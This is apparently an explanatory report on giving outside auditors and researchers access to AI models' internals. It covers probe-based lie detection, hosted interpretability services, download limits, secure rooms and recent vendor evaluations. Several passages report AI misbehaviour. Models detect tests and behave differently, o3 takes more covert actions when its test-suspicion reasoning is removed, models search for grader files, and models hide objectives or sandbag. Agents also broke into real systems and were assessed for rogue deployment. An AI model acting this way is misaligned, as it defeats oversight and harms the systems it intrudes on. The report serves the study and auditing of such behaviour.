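| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
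| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Decisive; the prediction alone gives an AUROC of about 0.5 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect a lie | Four open-weight language models | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 to the AUROC, and each later one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

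**Fairness.** A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Internals add little to this kind of audit because the outputs contain everything in the formula. The auditor mostly needs more outputs. Suppose a model approves about half the applicants in each group. An auditor who compares 50 people from each group will typically misestimate the gap in approval rates by about 10 percentage points, and one who compares 5,000 from each by about 1 point. A vendor can therefore withhold activations without obstructing the audit if it gives the auditor plenty of free queries.

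In the manipulation case, the auditor sends one input and the developer returns the model's response to a different one, chosen so that the prediction flips but looks just as confident. A probe given only the prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the developer's substituted input that later layers discard, so the probe can detect that they don't match the input the auditor sent.

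These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, so access was necessary in this experiment but far from sufficient. The result also depends on the developer handing over the real activations from the substituted run. A developer more determined to cheat could try to fake those too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than faking an answer, but a researcher using a vendor's own service would still have to trust the vendor to run the right model honestly.

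For the third task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

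| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a hidden layer makes the most difference when there are few labelled transcripts. In this table, 3,000 labelled transcripts without hidden layers did nearly as well as 100 with one, and on Mistral's model extra transcripts could fully make up for missing layers. A vendor could read these results as a reason to offer more queries instead of internals. But the researchers knew which replies were lies because they had told the model to lie, and nobody has 3,000 confirmed examples of a model deceiving people of its own accord.

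The audit needed little data. Goyal and colleagues averaged each hidden layer over the whole reply and compressed it to 256 numbers, so one layer for 3,000 replies comes to 768,000 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes each. Copying a leading model's parameters through its activations would take around a terabyte. A vendor could supply everything this audit needs under a very strict download limit, and because layers further in added so little, it could give access to just one of them.

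The findings may not apply to vendors' closed models. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark and open-weight models. The experiments also tested only reading activations, but interpretability researchers often need to alter them. The results are therefore much more informative about pass-or-fail audits than about interpretability research.

### Probes and unfamiliar lies

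A detector is useful only if it recognises lies that its makers didn't think of. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a model denied knowing an answer because the user had said they wanted to cause harm. In the second, it avoided the answer it would normally have chosen. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

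With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the others. When models avoided their normal answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes for this kind of lie did best with word probabilities and slightly worse when hidden layers were added. Training on more transcripts also usually made the probes that used hidden layers worse at detecting new kinds of lie, even as they improved on the familiar kind.

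One likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which wasn't in the text they were given but would have left traces in the activations. If so, the high scores on the familiar lies exaggerate the value of internals, since real deception may not begin with an order to deceive. Goyal and colleagues found some support for this explanation on Llama, where the probes did best on the claims about the model's own description. The hidden instructions for those claims can also tell the model to lie.

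A vendor can fairly argue that today's lie-detection probes are too unreliable to justify giving auditors access to a model's internals to run them. That is a weaker argument against giving access to researchers, who need to study a variety of models to find out why the probes fail and to build better ones.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Black-box testing assumes that a model will behave in use roughly as it behaves in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell the two apart, threatens this assumption. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that leading models can already do this with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and try to work out what the grader wants. It also reports that awareness rose from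 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. The experimental models were still in training, so the comparison may overstate the trend in released products.

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and employs Hobbhahn, ran the experiment with OpenAI and describes it in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited o3's written reasoning as it worked. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test could therefore have missed almost half the covert behaviour. The researchers needed more than black-box access to edit the reasoning, but they didn't need activations, because the reasoning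 is text.

Activations matter if a model recognises a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's text 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, it found unwritten signs 6.5% of the time. An auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these signs. A later analysis with another translation tool found unwritten signs 16% of the time.

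These percentages depend on whether the tools read the activations correctly, and the probes in the lie-detection study show how easily a tool can detect something other than what it was built to find. In a stronger kind of experiment on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, and some forms of misbehaviour increased. This suggests that the patterns had been influencing the models' behaviour. It could also mean that interfering with a model makes it behave worse in general, much as the honesty tool in AuditBench produced false confessions. Researchers could check by suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength and comparing the results, but only if they can alter activations.

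Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have intermediate activations wherever a model might plausibly be sandbagging or recognising tests. It also wants vendors that use tools to suppress evaluation awareness to give evaluators equivalent tools. Apollo's work is testing models, so it has an interest in this access. But its argument is more convincing than a general appeal for openness, because Apollo identifies a measurement that vendors have made and outsiders can't repeat.

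An alternative is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic tried giving an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code from deployed systems, instead of having the auditor invent them. In audits for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a better score, the tests' average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models didn't cheat significantly more or less. Perhaps recognizing the earlier tests had not been making the models cheat much less, or perhaps the new tests were still not convincing enough. An auditor who sees only the text can't easily tell which explanation is right.

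### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Vendors can tell interpretability researchers to study the models that anyone can download, and researchers haven't made full use of those. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers from an earlier review of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model each had studied. They compared the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better ones had become available.

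Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute that gap, which secrecy can't explain, to engineering and infrastructure, because the largest models have to run across many processors and researchers have to fit their experiments around the setup this requires. So even if vendors opened every closed model, most academics would still struggle to study them unless somebody hosted the models and handled the engineering.

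The survey is now old, but recent work shows a similar pattern. The AuditBench models, the sandbagging models and one of the four models in the lie-detection study all came from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Some of this work could have used open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, but researchers often choose an older model because its size is manageable and others have already built tools for it. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, and AuditBench used them.

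Lack of access to a proprietary model's internals hardly matters for many questions. Researchers can use an open-weight model to study how transformers keep track of names, or to test whether a new kind of probe works at all. An open-weight model may even be better than a vendor's service, because researchers can retrain it however they like, as they did to plant behaviours for AuditBench, and others can repeat the experiment years later without worrying that a vendor has withdrawn the model.

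Open-weight models are poorer substitutes when the question is about one particular closed model. Sheshadri and colleagues replicated the auditing game by training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents that had given Claude its hidden objective. The tricks that had sometimes made Claude reveal that objective, such as having the model write the user's next message, almost never worked on the finished Llama version. The team also used a simpler training method, so the change of model may not be the cause. Still, anyone who had studied only the Llama version would have underestimated how well those tricks worked on Claude.

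The replication found a feature inside Llama that was active whenever the model applied one of its planted biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. Before Llama was trained to have these biases, the same feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues aren't sure that finding it would have helped an auditing team work out the hidden objective. An auditor who had labelled Llama's features before that training and relied on the labels afterwards could easily have overlooked it. Labels from an open-weight model are even less likely to fit a closed one, which has different features.

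The benefit of access to internals also varies among open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues' probes could detect lies from text alone with an AUROC of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Access to internals added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. A regulator who used Gemma to decide how much access auditors need would have concluded that internals added little. There is no particular reason to expect Claude or GPT to resemble one of these models more than the other.

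Refusing access therefore does little harm to general research on how language models work, but much more to outside scrutiny of individual products. Vendors' own researchers can examine those products, and Anthropic has published some of what it found. But outsiders cannot use Llama to check whether Mythos Preview recognised 6.5% of its tests as tests without writing that down. They would need access to Mythos Preview's activations.

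## Ways to study a model without holding its parameters

An outsider who wants to check what Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview needs the model's activations but not a copy of the model. The researcher could work in a guarded room at the vendor's offices, or send experiments over a network to a server that holds the model. Engineers are also developing hardware and cryptography that could hide the parameters even from whoever owns the server.

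### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

Bau's group at Northeastern University has built the hosted design and opened it to researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with a short experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. When the researcher sets three activations in layer 16 to 10, the model continues the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

NNsight records the experiment's three lines of Python as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph is a list of operations, with arrows showing which result feeds into which. The model's computation is a graph of the same kind, and two types of arrow connect it to the experiment. A getter carries a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment to the model. Here, a setter writes 10 into three places in layer 16, a getter reads the model's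 output, and a "save" instruction marks that output to be returned to the researcher.

The arrows can't form a loop. A researcher can use a value from layer 10 to alter layer 20, but can't use a value from layer 20 to alter layer 10 in the same run, because the model computes layer 10 first.

The researcher can run the finished graph on their own computer or, by changing one setting, send it to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. NDIF runs the model and performs the researcher's operations at the points where the arrows connect. If a model is too large for one processor, as Llama 3.1 405B is, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' system runs the experiment across all the processors that hold part of the model and gathers the results. The server returns only the values marked for saving.

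NDIF lets many people use the same loaded copy of a model. On an ordinary research cluster, each of them would have to load the model first, and loading time grows almost in proportion to model size. NDIF users skip that step, but the network adds a roughly constant delay. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than a private cluster for those with about 3 billion or more.

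Anthropic built a similar tool for its own staff, called Garçon, which it described in 2021. Garçon lets a researcher run any code, so two people can't safely share a copy of the model, and giving each a separate copy is expensive. NDIF's users can share one because NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and gives nobody direct access to the parameters. Researchers who want to know what a different parameter would do can simulate the change in their own run. The list is meant to stop researchers from disturbing one another's experiments, but a vendor could shorten it to make the parameters harder to steal too.

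So far NDIF serves only open-weight models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the older gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell, and NDIF offers to load others on demand. The service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and is free for researchers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to set up a compatible cluster in Europe, so the design isn't tied to one institution.

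Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the absence of models like GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They think vendors could adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. The server software is free, so a vendor could install it on its own machines. But nobody has much reason to steal a model from NDIF when they can download it elsewhere, so NDIF's record so far is little evidence of how well the design would resist a determined thief.

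### What a download limit protects

Bau doesn't dispute that vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and a footnote in his July 2024 memo describes how a host could guard against theft. Contracts would forbid users to extract the parameters, and the host would limit how much data could leave the server. He doesn't expect the limit to hinder researchers much, because they can do their analysis on the server and download only the results.

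Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide some support for that expectation in their comparison of NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over many people's computers. A Petals user who wants to alter an activation has to download it, change it and send it back. NDIF was much faster at the same experiment because it altered the activations and scored the result on the server, then returned only the scores. Their aim was speed, but an experiment designed this way also fits within a tight download limit.

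How long a theft would take is simple to calculate. If a model has N parameters stored in b bytes each, and k accounts may each download c bytes a day, then

days needed = N × b / (k × c)

A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If each account could download at most 1 gigabyte a day, one account would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy it. A hundred accounts would need 20 days. About 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies in February 2026, could do it in two hours. A limit on each account therefore works only if the host's identity checks can stop one group from using many accounts.

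A limit on the whole service doesn't have this weakness. The last column of the table is based on an assumed limit of 5 gigabytes a day for all users combined.

| Accounts working together | 1 GB a day per account | 1 GB a day per account and 5 GB in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 days | 2,000 days |
| 100 | 20 days | 400 days |
| 24,000 | 2 hours | 400 days |

The total limit is closer to what Bau intends. He wants a theft to need the combined bandwidth of every user for many months or years, which would make it "highly detectable". A thief who took the full 5 gigabytes every day would leave none for other researchers, who would complain. The theft would also take 400 days, longer than the four to eight months that open-weight models seem to need to catch up with closed ones, so a comparable model would probably be free to download before the thief finished.

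These times are for a copy at full precision. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up only half a terabyte, and stealing it would take 100 days instead of 400, which is uncomfortably short. A total limit of 2 gigabytes a day would raise that to 250 days. If the service lets researchers run any calculation on the server, a thief can also solve for the parameters there and download only the answer, which is about half as much data as the raw activations.

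Two gigabytes a day shared among 200 researchers is 10 megabytes each. That is plenty for some work. The activations in the lie-detection study came to about 1.5 megabytes for one layer of one model, and an average over 100,000 sentences takes up a few bytes. But it is far too little to train a sparse autoencoder on a researcher's own computer, because one layer's activations for a billion tokens fill 20 terabytes in a model of width 10,000. The host would have to train the autoencoder on its own machines and would probably have to keep it there, since one with 100,000 features takes up about 4 gigabytes. A tight download limit therefore moves computing costs from the researcher to the host.

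No practical limit protects the architecture. To write the experiment about truth and lies, a researcher has to know that the model's layer 16 contains a component called "down_proj", and that this component receives at least 8,930 values, because one of the three that the researcher changes is number 8,929, counting from zero. To catch mistakes early, NNsight can also check the sizes of the values on the researcher's own computer before it sends anything, which puts part of the architecture on that computer before the first download.

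Abilities are also hard to protect this way. A gigabyte of text holds roughly 250 million tokens, or 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At that length, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about in February 2026 would come to about 64 gigabytes. The whole service could release that much in under two weeks at 5 gigabytes a day. The host would need a separate limit on how much text the model writes. Many interpretability experiments could run under a very low limit, since they need the model to predict only one token. Rivals can already buy Claude's answers, so the research service would matter to them mainly if it were cheaper or had weaker safeguards than the commercial one.

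### Who should run the service

Bau wants some of the hosts to be neutral, meaning they don't compete with their users or with the companies whose models they run. The service funded by the National Science Foundation would be the first. Neutrality protects users as well as vendors. Bau points out that a company building a product on a vendor's model is reluctant to show any valuable fine-tuning data to that vendor if it could become a competitor. Researchers looking for faults in a vendor's model might also prefer to work on machines the vendor can't monitor.

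For the vendor, however, a neutral host replaces the risk from researchers with a larger one, because someone who breaks into the host can take the whole model without needing activations or having to get around download limits. NDIF gets its computing capacity from a university supercomputing centre, and a vendor would want strong evidence that such a centre could keep out the criminal groups and corporate spies that the vendor's own security is designed to stop. Few vendors are likely to take that risk with their newest model, though they might with an older one, whose theft would harm them less.

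Alternatively, the vendor can run the service itself. In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager set out what researchers would want from a vendor's "research API". Besides access to logits and fine-tuning, they recommended that the vendor tell researchers which model they are using and how it was trained, keep old versions available, and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. A researcher with small, medium and large versions of a model can see at what size an ability appears.

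They left out reading and altering internals because the information was sensitive and the methods were new. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic uses such methods to test its own models and publishes the results. The technical obstacle is smaller too. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that interpretability needed "full code access to the model", and that it might one day be possible through an API but wasn't yet. NNsight came out the following year, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say researchers can use it to write any experiment they could write with the standard tools on their own model.

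Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether outsiders could experiment on a model's internals without learning its exact parameter values. One tentatively thought they could, by mapping which parts of a model matter for a task without seeing those values. Another objected that any such service would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as how many components the model has and how large they are. That is true of a service like NDIF, where people write their own code that refers to parts of the model by name, but a service that offered only a fixed set of options could reveal much less.

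With such a menu, a researcher might have the service train a probe about 60% of the way through the model and return only the probe's accuracy. Or the researcher might submit a set of prompts, have the service switch off each attention head in turn, and get back the size of the ten largest effects. Neither result reveals how many layers or heads the model has. The menu also makes stealing parameters much harder, because it never returns raw activations. But researchers can run only the experiments that the vendor thought to offer, and interpretability methods change every year. A menu written in 2023 would probably not have included translating activations into words, which Anthropic has since used to look for signs that a model has detected it is being tested.

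Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, for something between a fixed menu of operations and freedom to run any code. Researchers write and debug their code on a mock version of the system, then submit it to run on the real one. If the mock has the same number of layers as the real model, it reveals that number. If it doesn't, researchers have to write code that works for any number of layers, which is possible for many experiments but awkward for a study of one particular attention head. The vendor can also read the code before running it, though this takes time when hundreds of researchers submit code.

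Vendors and researchers are likely to disagree about updates. One advantage of hosting, according to Bau, is that the host can automatically replace a model when someone finds a new risk. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers want a version that stays the same, so that others can repeat an experiment years later. A vendor could satisfy both by updating the model it sells and keeping the old version on the research service, where fewer people can reach it, but it would then have to pay for hardware to run a model that earns nothing.

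The research service would probably have to be separate from the commercial one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that widely used software for serving language models to many customers, such as vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, offers only black-box access. Bucknall and Trager write that strict security could slow the service for paying customers if researchers used the same system.

The largest drawback of a vendor-run service is that the vendor chooses the researchers and may turn away those whose work could embarrass it. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board separate from the company's own research should judge each project, and that more trusted researchers should get more sensitive access under confidentiality agreements. They admit that defining who counts as a researcher and sorting applicants into levels fairly are both hard. A board that answers to the company's management could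 still favour projects that are harmless to the company. An outside organisation could choose the researchers while the model stays with the vendor, which would avoid the main weakness of a neutral host. Bucknall and Trager warn that such an organisation would have to respect competition law and should not concentrate power further in the leading companies.

### Secure rooms and what people remember

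An auditor in a secure room can examine everything, including the parameters, on a machine the vendor controls. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for sensitive visits. A company can screen visitors, escort them, and give them temporary accounts that expire automatically. It can also record which files they open, keep visitors' devices off the wireless network, and divide the work so no visitor sees more than their part requires.

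Having outsiders work in a guarded room is probably the best protection against copying when they need full access. A visitor can't memorise a trillion numbers, and a guard can look for a disk large enough to hold them. The room also makes misuse harder. Charnock and colleagues worry that a malicious evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to help with a cyberattack. That would be difficult on a machine with no internet connection and with an escort watching.

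Visitors who study a model in a secure room can still remember what they learn. The width of a model or the idea behind a new training method is easy to remember, and a download limit doesn't protect these secrets either. An evaluator could pass them on without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues fear. For example, if an engineer at a rival company asked whether some approach was worth trying, even the evaluator's hesitation could be informative.

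Departing employees are a bigger leak risk than visiting auditors. AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, and someone who spent three years building a model knows far more about it than someone who spent three weeks testing it. AI companies already live with this risk, which is a good answer to a vendor that treats an audit as an extraordinary danger.

But it doesn't show that the extra risk is worth taking. A company has to hire people to build its models, and accepts that some will leave, but it doesn't have to admit auditors unless a law or a customer requires it. It also has more influence over its staff, whose pay and careers depend on it, than over an auditor who has only signed a contract. And an employee usually leaves for one rival, while a busy auditor might visit every leading company in the same year.

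Financial auditors have the same problem, since one firm can examine the books of competing companies. They handle it with training, confidentiality clauses and, in the United States, legal rules on conflicts of interest. AI companies could adopt most of these measures. A contract could also bar an evaluator from working for a competitor for some months after a visit, by which time much of what they saw would be out of date. Few of these rules would suit academic interpretability researchers, whose jobs involve discussing their work publicly and whose students often take jobs at AI companies.

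Rooms also hold few people. If a vendor had ten desks and each project took three months, it could support 40 projects a year. By comparison, NDIF advertises links with more than 100 universities and labs. The vendor would also need staff to escort visitors and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough people with experience of this work. A room therefore suits a small team auditing one company much better than a field of researchers who each want to try something different.

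### Hiding the model from the machine's owner

Secure rooms and neutral hosts depend on trusting someone with the model's parameters. Whoever oversees a secret has to know it, and then someone has to oversee them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the recursive oversight problem and describes techniques that let people compute with information they can't read, or check a computation they can't see.

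A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. Data enters encrypted, and the processor decrypts it inside, where even the machine's owner can't see it. The enclave can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running. Using hardware this way is called confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption is purely mathematical and lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they must work together to get a result. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its secret parts.

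| Technique | From whom it can hide the parameters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The owner of the machine | Everyone involved has to be online at the same time |
| Homomorphic encryption | The owner of the machine | Heavy computation even for simple tasks |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each participant on their own | Heavy traffic between the participants |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The person checking the result | Not yet efficient enough for very large computations |

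Enclaves would help most when a neutral host, such as a university, runs the model. The vendor could send the model in encrypted form, and the university's administrators could not read it. The vendor would still depend on the chip maker, because a flaw in the processor could expose everything in the enclave. If the vendor hosts the model itself, an enclave does little to prevent theft by researchers, who have no access to the machine anyway. It could still hide an experiment from the vendor, which would matter to a researcher who was testing for a fault and didn't want the vendor to prepare for the test.

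Multi-party computation could also divide control of a model. If a vendor and a university each held part of what was needed to run it, neither could run it alone, and the vendor could withdraw its consent. Bluemke and colleagues suggest using this method to spread control of an especially sensitive model among several parties, so that research goes ahead only if all of them approve.

Zero-knowledge proofs address a concern of researchers rather than vendors. An outsider who sends an experiment to a vendor can't see which model produced the results. The vendor would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model that doesn't reveal the parameters. It could then prove that the model with this fingerprint ran the researcher's experiment. To show that its customers were using the same model, the vendor would also have to attach proofs to ordinary answers, which would mean proving an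 enormous number of computations.

None of these techniques limits what the results reveal. If a researcher asks for the activations before and after a grid of parameters, an enclave will keep the grid secret from the machine's owner but still give the researcher everything needed to work it out. Bluemke and colleagues treat protecting the results as a separate problem. The main tool for it is differential privacy, which usually works by adding enough noise that nobody can trace a result back to one person's record. It suits statistics about many people better than interpretability, because enough noise to hide the parameters could also hide the small effects researchers are looking for. A host using an enclave would therefore still need a download limit or a menu.

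There is little practical experience with models of this size. Bluemke and colleagues describe a plan by Twitter, Microsoft and three governments to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommender systems with OpenMined's PySyft software. That tested letting outsiders run code on systems they couldn't copy, but choosing posts for a feed is a different task from running a large language model. Hardware protection has since become available for large models, at least commercially. Phala's *Nous* lists an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters that customers can use on Intel's version of an enclave. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale.

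Speed matters because a slower service can run fewer experiments on the same chips. Suppose a study needs 3,000 runs that ordinarily take one second each, or 50 minutes in total. If protection made each run 10% slower, the study would take 55 minutes, which is an acceptable delay. If it made each run a thousand times slower, the study would take about five weeks. Enclaves are more likely to stay close to the 10% slowdown because the processor does ordinary arithmetic inside the sealed area, while homomorphic encryption makes the arithmetic itself harder. For the next few years, an enclave with a download limit looks like a more realistic way to protect a hosted model than computing on encrypted parameters.

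The table compares the designs on vendors' and researchers' objections. The designs in the last two rows supplement a hosted service and can't replace one.

| Design | Theft of the parameters | Exposure of the architecture | Know-how carried to rivals | Doubt about which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host with a download limit | Slow through the service, but the host holds a full copy that others could steal | Exposed | Mostly limited to the architecture | Small, if the vendor supplied the right model |
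| Vendor-run service with free code and a download limit | Slow, and no copy leaves the vendor | Exposed | Mostly limited to the architecture | Researchers have to trust the vendor |
| Vendor-run service with a fixed menu | Very hard | Largely hidden | Small | Researchers have to trust the vendor |
| Secure room | Hard, if guards and software controls work | Exposed to visitors | The main weakness | Small, if visitors can inspect the system |
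| Secure enclave, added to a service | Protects against the host's own staff, not against what results reveal | No change | No change | Reduced, because the enclave can report what it runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof, added to a service | No change | No change | No change | Removed for each run that comes with a proof, but too costly at scale so far |

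## What access vendors have granted to outside evaluators

Vendors that let outsiders examine their models in 2026 mostly chose something close to the secure room, with a few named people working under contract. What those people could see is a useful check on the companies' stated reasons for secrecy, because a company that shows information to an outsider must think a contract can protect it.

Outside testing has become deeper over time. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

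### Four companies' internal models

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning text, which vendors usually hide from customers. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't have made it highly resistant to security and monitoring.

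Sharing the reasoning text with METR is consistent with the vendors' fear of distillation, since METR has no competing model to train and presumably needed far less text than a distillation campaign collects. But it means the vendors don't consider hidden reasoning too sensitive for any outsider to read. METR does not mention receiving activations.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

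The companies still had much control over what the public learned. Each could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of non-public information, so a company that disliked METR's findings could have withdrawn, and readers might never have known it took part. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this explicitly only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

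METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This also affected the design of the exercise and how hard METR pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but even an evaluator with full access may hold back if the company can decline to invite it again.

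### Two reviews at OpenAI

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to an October Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, the researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the two days originally planned.

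The three researchers had too much material to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More access would not have solved this without more people or time.

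OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

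From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, each sending one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them computers that never left the building.

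OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell how much, if anything, OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

In August, Anthropic said it planned to have METR independently review the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests.

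### The September promises and the talks that followed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company for a period under agreed terms. Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

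Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

In private, the companies were apparently less generous at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

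Both companies disputed this account, though neither flatly denied it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. The METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed its monitoring system that summer had not had that right.

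The people who spoke to Reuters described an argument about trade secrets, in which the companies feared that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a new training method makes a model faster but also more likely to hide its mistakes. An evaluator can warn the public that the model hides mistakes without mentioning the method. But other experts would want to know the cause, so they could judge whether the evaluator was right and avoid the same problem, and the company may regard the method as one of its most valuable secrets.

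A contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's account of the compromises it made earlier in the year supports her claim.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

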